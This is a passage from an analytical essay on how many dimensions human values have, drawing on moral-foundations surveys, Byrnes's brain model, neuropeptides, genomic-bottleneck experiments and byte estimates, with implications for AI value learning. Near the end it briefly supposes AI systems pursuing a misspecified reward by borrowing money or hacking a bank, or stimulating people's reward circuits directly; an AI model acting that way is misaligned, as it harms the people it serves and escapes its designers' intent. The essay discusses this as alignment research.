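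Moral foundations questionnaires are more informative about r, the number of dimensions people share, because they record how the same people answer many questions. They support the idea that a learner can find out a fair amount about a new person quickly. After 36 answers, the new questionnaire gives six scores that are reasonably consistent in all 19 countries. But the intended foundation leaves about two thirds of the variation in a typical answer unexplained, so six is better read as the number of broad themes than as an upper limit on r. The estimates from language-model preference data had a similar weakness, because they also depended on which differences the data contained.

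The questionnaires can't be used to count the values that everybody agrees on. If nearly all respondents object to torture as strongly as the scale allows, their answers hardly vary, so they can't correlate with anything or form a factor. Atari and colleagues considered removing statements that most people answered at one end of the scale, which is sensible in a test meant to compare people. But a machine that acts for people needs the values everybody shares more than it needs most others. There could be hundreds of them, each with its own feature. They would then add hundreds to k but at most one dimension to r, because everyone would give them the same weights. The machine would have to learn those weights only once, but surveys of how people differ can't show how many there are.

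## Evidence from brains and genomes

Surveys can show how many ways people differ, but not why there should be few. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* bases its explanation on evolution's need for small genetic changes with local effects. Zarncke has in mind the channels in AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's brain model, but doesn't commit to particular ones.

### An innate part that trains a learning part

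In *Two subsystems*, a post from the series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes (2026) divides the brain into two parts. One, the *learning subsystem*, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Its output is useless early in life, and experience gradually adjusts its billions or trillions of connections. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay on this view in Asterisk, compares the cortex to an untrained neural network that could learn to drive a car as readily as to produce language.

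The *steering subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and the genome specifies its rules. Byrnes compares them to the rules in tax software, each of which handles one specific case. Some act directly on the body, such as the one that gives a cold person goosebumps. Others send signals to the learning subsystem, most importantly reward. A human brainstem might reward high social status and a squirrel's might reward burying nuts, so similar learning algorithms produce very different animals. The steering subsystem also sends error signals and settings for the learning process, and it draws a newborn's attention to faces and speech.

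Byrnes has a good argument for why the two parts communicate through special signals. The visual cortex learns from scratch, so no gene can specify in advance which of its neurons will respond to a diving hawk. A mouse therefore has a separate, innate detector for dark shapes that expand overhead, with a direct connection to the circuit for running away. Genes also can't refer to learned concepts such as debt or soy sauce. They can make a person want to get out of debt only indirectly, by rewarding or punishing things that the steering subsystem can detect.

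This makes some kind of bottleneck likely, but it doesn't limit how many signals there are or how many things trigger them. The model is also disputable. In *Big picture of motivation*, a later post in the series, Byrnes describes the contents as personal beliefs, not a consensus among neuroscientists.

### How many channels there are

The thousands of lines of pseudocode that Zarncke mentions match an estimate by Byrnes in *Book review*, a post about Gareth Leng's book on the hypothalamus. Byrnes estimates, with little confidence, that the human hypothalamus alone, which is 0.3% of the brain, would need a few thousand lines. The brainstem would need more.

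A line of code doesn't necessarily add a dimension of value. For example, one group of rules responds to undernourishment in an animal by producing hunger, making food more rewarding, reducing fertility and dulling pain, and only some of these effects concern reward. But if only one line in ten added a new condition for finding something good or bad, 3,000 lines would give 300 features, far more than the ten in Zarncke's calculation.

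The brain's chemical signals offer better support for Zarncke. *Neuropeptides* are small molecules that many neurons release in addition to their ordinary transmitters. They spread widely and typically last for minutes, at least 10,000 times longer than ordinary transmitters, so each one can carry only a slowly changing message. Injecting one neuropeptide into the brain makes an animal eat, and injecting another makes it stop. Neuropeptides look very much like a low-bandwidth channel that controls a whole range of behaviour.

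Neuroscientists know of more than a hundred neuropeptides. Even if each of a hundred could only be high or low, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations. The number of neuropeptides isn't a measure of how many dimensions human values have, since many neuropeptides have little to do with motivation and one can serve several purposes. For example, a single group of oxytocin neurons in rats controls three processes at once.

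Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, divide the brain the same way as Zarncke but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They draw on recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons into thousands of types by the genes they use. The cortex and cerebellum contain most of the neurons but relatively few of the types. Deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety. Chen and Macosko take this as a sign that the steering subsystem works as a "high-dimensional" reward function, with specialised cells for many pleasures and aversions.

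The number of cell types probably overstates the number of dimensions, because many of these cells run reflexes. Swallowing, for example, requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. The paper is also a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and its authors thank Byrnes for inspiring the framework, so it isn't independent support for his model. But the atlases are independent of Byrnes, and they make it hard to describe the innate part of motivation as a few simple channels.

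### Whether local changes require few channels

The premise about local changes may even count against having few channels. Suppose everything a driver cares about passes through three innate channels, for danger, hurry and comfort. A mutation that strengthens the danger channel would make the driver warier of ice, cliffs, dogs and strangers. To make the driver warier of ice alone, a mutation would have to change something that only ice affects. The more separate parts the system has, the easier it is to alter one behaviour without disturbing the rest.

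Steering by reward has an advantage that fits Zarncke's argument. If a mutation makes food more rewarding, the animal will apply everything it has learned about finding food, without genes having to change each habit separately. But an animal with hundreds of separate rewards could benefit in the same way.

Inherited behaviour can change in specific ways. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes closely related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows. Pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. This shows that the difference is inherited, but not how many genetic changes caused it or whether those changes affect other behaviour.

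Byrnes mentions highly capable sociopaths, who understand ethics but don't care about it and seem to lack some usual social instincts. If drives can be missing while general intelligence remains, the two must be at least partly separate. The LessWrong essay *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* makes a similar point about biochemistry, where feedback loops often keep a change in one part of a pathway from spreading. This evidence is compatible with local genetic effects, but it suggests many loosely connected parts rather than a few shared ones.

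### What fits into a genome

A separate argument for a bottleneck is that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. Zador compares this with the brain's wiring. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and identifying the target of each connection takes 37 bits. A full list would therefore take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times as many as the genome can hold. *Lost in translation* uses an estimate of only one bit per connection, and the genome is still too small by a factor of about 17,000.

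Small animals don't face this limit. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which connect to which has 91,204 yes-or-no entries. Its genome could hold that table about 2,000 times. A human genome has to contain rules for growing a brain rather than a list of its connections. Zador calls this compression the *genomic bottleneck*.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested how far such rules can compress a neural network. They used a small network as the genome. It takes binary labels for two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of their connection. They alternated between training the large network on a task and training the small one to reproduce the large one's connections. They then measured how well a large network generated by the small one performed before any training of its own.

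| Task | Compression | Performance at "birth" |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct (98% after ordinary training) |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct (89% after ordinary training) |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | about 3,500-fold | nearly as good as after ordinary training |
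| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | close to the level after ordinary training |

A short genome can therefore produce complicated behaviour, though the minimum length varies enormously between tasks. In the digit task, the compressed network's connections also had fewer dimensions than an ordinary network's. But these results concern the wiring that produces behaviour, not the goal. Compressing the BeamRider player doesn't change how the game is scored. A short description also doesn't imply few features, since the compressed player takes in all 6,400 pixels of its input even though fewer than 1,000 numbers are enough to describe its connections.

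The cheetah experiment is the most interesting hint that compression might affect something like motivation. Ordinary networks often earned their reward by tumbling or sliding on their backs, while the compressed networks learned only normal running. The compressed networks also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck discourages strange solutions that work only in one setting. If evolution has a similar effect, it might favour innate tendencies that carry over to new circumstances, however many features they depend on.

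The genome is far too small to hold a complete wiring diagram of the brain, but it has plenty of room for a thousand dimensions of value, so its size doesn't imply a small k. A reward with a thousand weights, each specified to one part in 100, takes 6,644 bits, about a millionth of the genome. Even if defining each feature took another 1,000 bytes, the whole reward would use only 0.13% of the genome. Genome size isn't a fixed limit, either. Zador notes that one species of lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours.

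### Whether reward is a single number

In the classic account of dopamine, certain neurons broadcast a single number that represents how much better or worse things turned out than expected. If the brain had only this signal, innate drives could influence learning only through that number.

Dopamine neurons serve different functions in different parts of the brain. Chen and Macosko cite a 2016 study by Matthews and colleagues in which a group of dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe, part of the brainstem, represented the experience of social isolation. They also cite a 2022 study that profiled individual human dopamine neurons and identified a population that dies selectively in Parkinson's disease. Leng describes two groups in the hypothalamus, one that regulates the hormone prolactin and one that regulates a different hormone. These two groups have more to do with hormones than with reward,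 so the number of dopamine populations isn't the number of reward signals.

Evidence for separate motives is stronger outside the dopamine system. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells can cause thirst, itching, nausea or a feeling of suffocation. Chen and Macosko also describe patients in whom electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame or extreme generosity.

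In Byrnes's account, which lies between one signal and many, a main reward signal reaches only part of the learning subsystem, and other parts receive other signals. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, a summary of the series, also describes a "multi-dimensional value function", in which the brain learns to predict several things about a course of action instead of only its total reward.

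Even if the brain computes a single reward number, we would learn little about k from that. An animal can't flee and feed at the same time, so its brain has to weigh different concerns against each other. Suppose its reward is the logarithm of its hours spent feeding plus the logarithm of its hours spent in company. The reward is one number, but it depends on both activities, and the animal does best by dividing a ten-hour day equally between them.

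Zarncke's argument is therefore about the wrong quantity. The 2004 formula depends on how many considerations go into the reward, not how many signals come out, and the brain may well combine a great many considerations into a few signals. Chen and Macosko also suppose this when they describe the steering subsystem as turning competing needs into pleasure, pain and drive.

### What experience adds

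One commenter under Zarncke's post objected that even if the innate reward is simple, the values a person learns from it may not be, because they also depend on a lifetime of complicated experience. The commenter added that any effective learning algorithm favours simple solutions, so human values might tend somewhat towards simplicity even without a genetic bottleneck.

A learner can develop complex preferences from a simple reward. Chen and Macosko give the example of AlphaZero, which was rewarded only with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, yet developed preferences among chess positions that nobody could write down in a few lines. A reader of Byrnes's book review imagined something similar in people. Innate circuits might respond to fast-moving objects and the smell of grass, and years of learning might then turn these simple triggers into a passion for a sport.

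By a rough calculation, the information people gain from experience could quickly exceed the innate part. At 40 characters a line, 3,000 lines of pseudocode take up about a million bits. Someone who absorbed one bit about what to value each waking minute would have about 7 million bits after 20 years.

Zarncke concedes that a dimension can have a long description and narrows the claim to one about architecture alone, that evolved agents with limited capacity compress their control objectives through a low-bandwidth interface. This is a reasonable claim about how brains work, but it doesn't answer the commenter's objection, because a mind trained through a narrow interface can still have very complicated preferences.

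People seem to value things other than their innate reward for their own sake, whereas AlphaZero's preferences among positions all serve the goal of winning. A machine that treated innate reward as people's only ultimate value might decide to stimulate their reward circuits directly, and most people would object. Someone who loves their daughter wants *her* to be well, and no gene can specify who she is. A value learner has to learn such attachments too, and they differ from person to person even if everyone shares the same innate drives.

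#### Estimates in bytes

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* estimates that human values take between 10⁸ and 10¹² bytes to describe, which would fit on a USB stick. The lower figure is based on what a competent outsider would need to know to look after people tolerably well, by analogy with a zookeeper, who might need ten thick books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, or roughly 100 megabytes. The upper figure allows for a hundred such books, with illustrations, on each of a hundred subjects, from medicine to sociology.

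The essay also uses the genome to set an upper limit of about 10 gigabytes. A machine with practically unlimited computing power could simulate people from their DNA, their crops' DNA and some facts about the Earth, then study the simulated societies to learn what they value. This would recover the values people have in common, but not those that come from a particular history or culture. A machine with realistic computing power would need the information in a more usable form, so the practical estimate can exceed the genome's limit.

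Even the lower figure, 10⁸ bytes, is 100,000 times as long as the 1,000-byte specification Yudkowsky imagined. At one bit per answer, it would take 800 million comparisons, or about 250 years of answering a question every ten seconds without a break. But much of this material is about how to keep people healthy, not what they want, and most of it is already in books. A comment on the essay points out that the relevant length is how much remains to be specified for a machine that has the internet.

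### AI systems without a human bottleneck

Zarncke's argument also applies to the values of AI systems themselves. People design these systems, and any evolutionary pressure on their architecture doesn't act on anything like values. If an AI has no human-like bottleneck, Zarncke concludes, inferring and stabilising its values "may be strictly harder" than doing the same for a person. If it does have one, the result depends on the bottleneck's structure, and the AI's values might generalise consistently but be incompatible with human ones.

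But an AI can have a narrower bottleneck than any animal. Byrnes imagines a programmer who rewards a system for increasing a bank balance, which is one feature and perhaps one line of code. This would work until the system became capable enough to borrow money or hack into the bank. The programmer wrote the reward and so doesn't have to infer it, but would still have to infer what the system had learned to pursue from it. The objection about experience applies to machines as much as to people.

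Chen and Macosko draw a nearly opposite lesson from the same model of the brain. They suggest that AI systems are hard to align partly because they lack a high-dimensional reward function like the one evolution built, in which many opposing drives keep each other in check. The taxi program failed because it had no such check. On this view, a machine with more dimensions of value could be safer, even if its values took more examples to learn.

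In some ways an AI is easier to study than a person. Developers can run it from the same state as often as they like, so a requirement of 191 million demonstrations would take computing power instead of human lifetimes. They can also inspect its activations. But they would still face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating what an agent wants from how it decides. A learner studying people can start by assuming that they usually dislike pain and hunger, but nobody has a comparable assumption to start from for a machine whose drives are unlike those of any animal.
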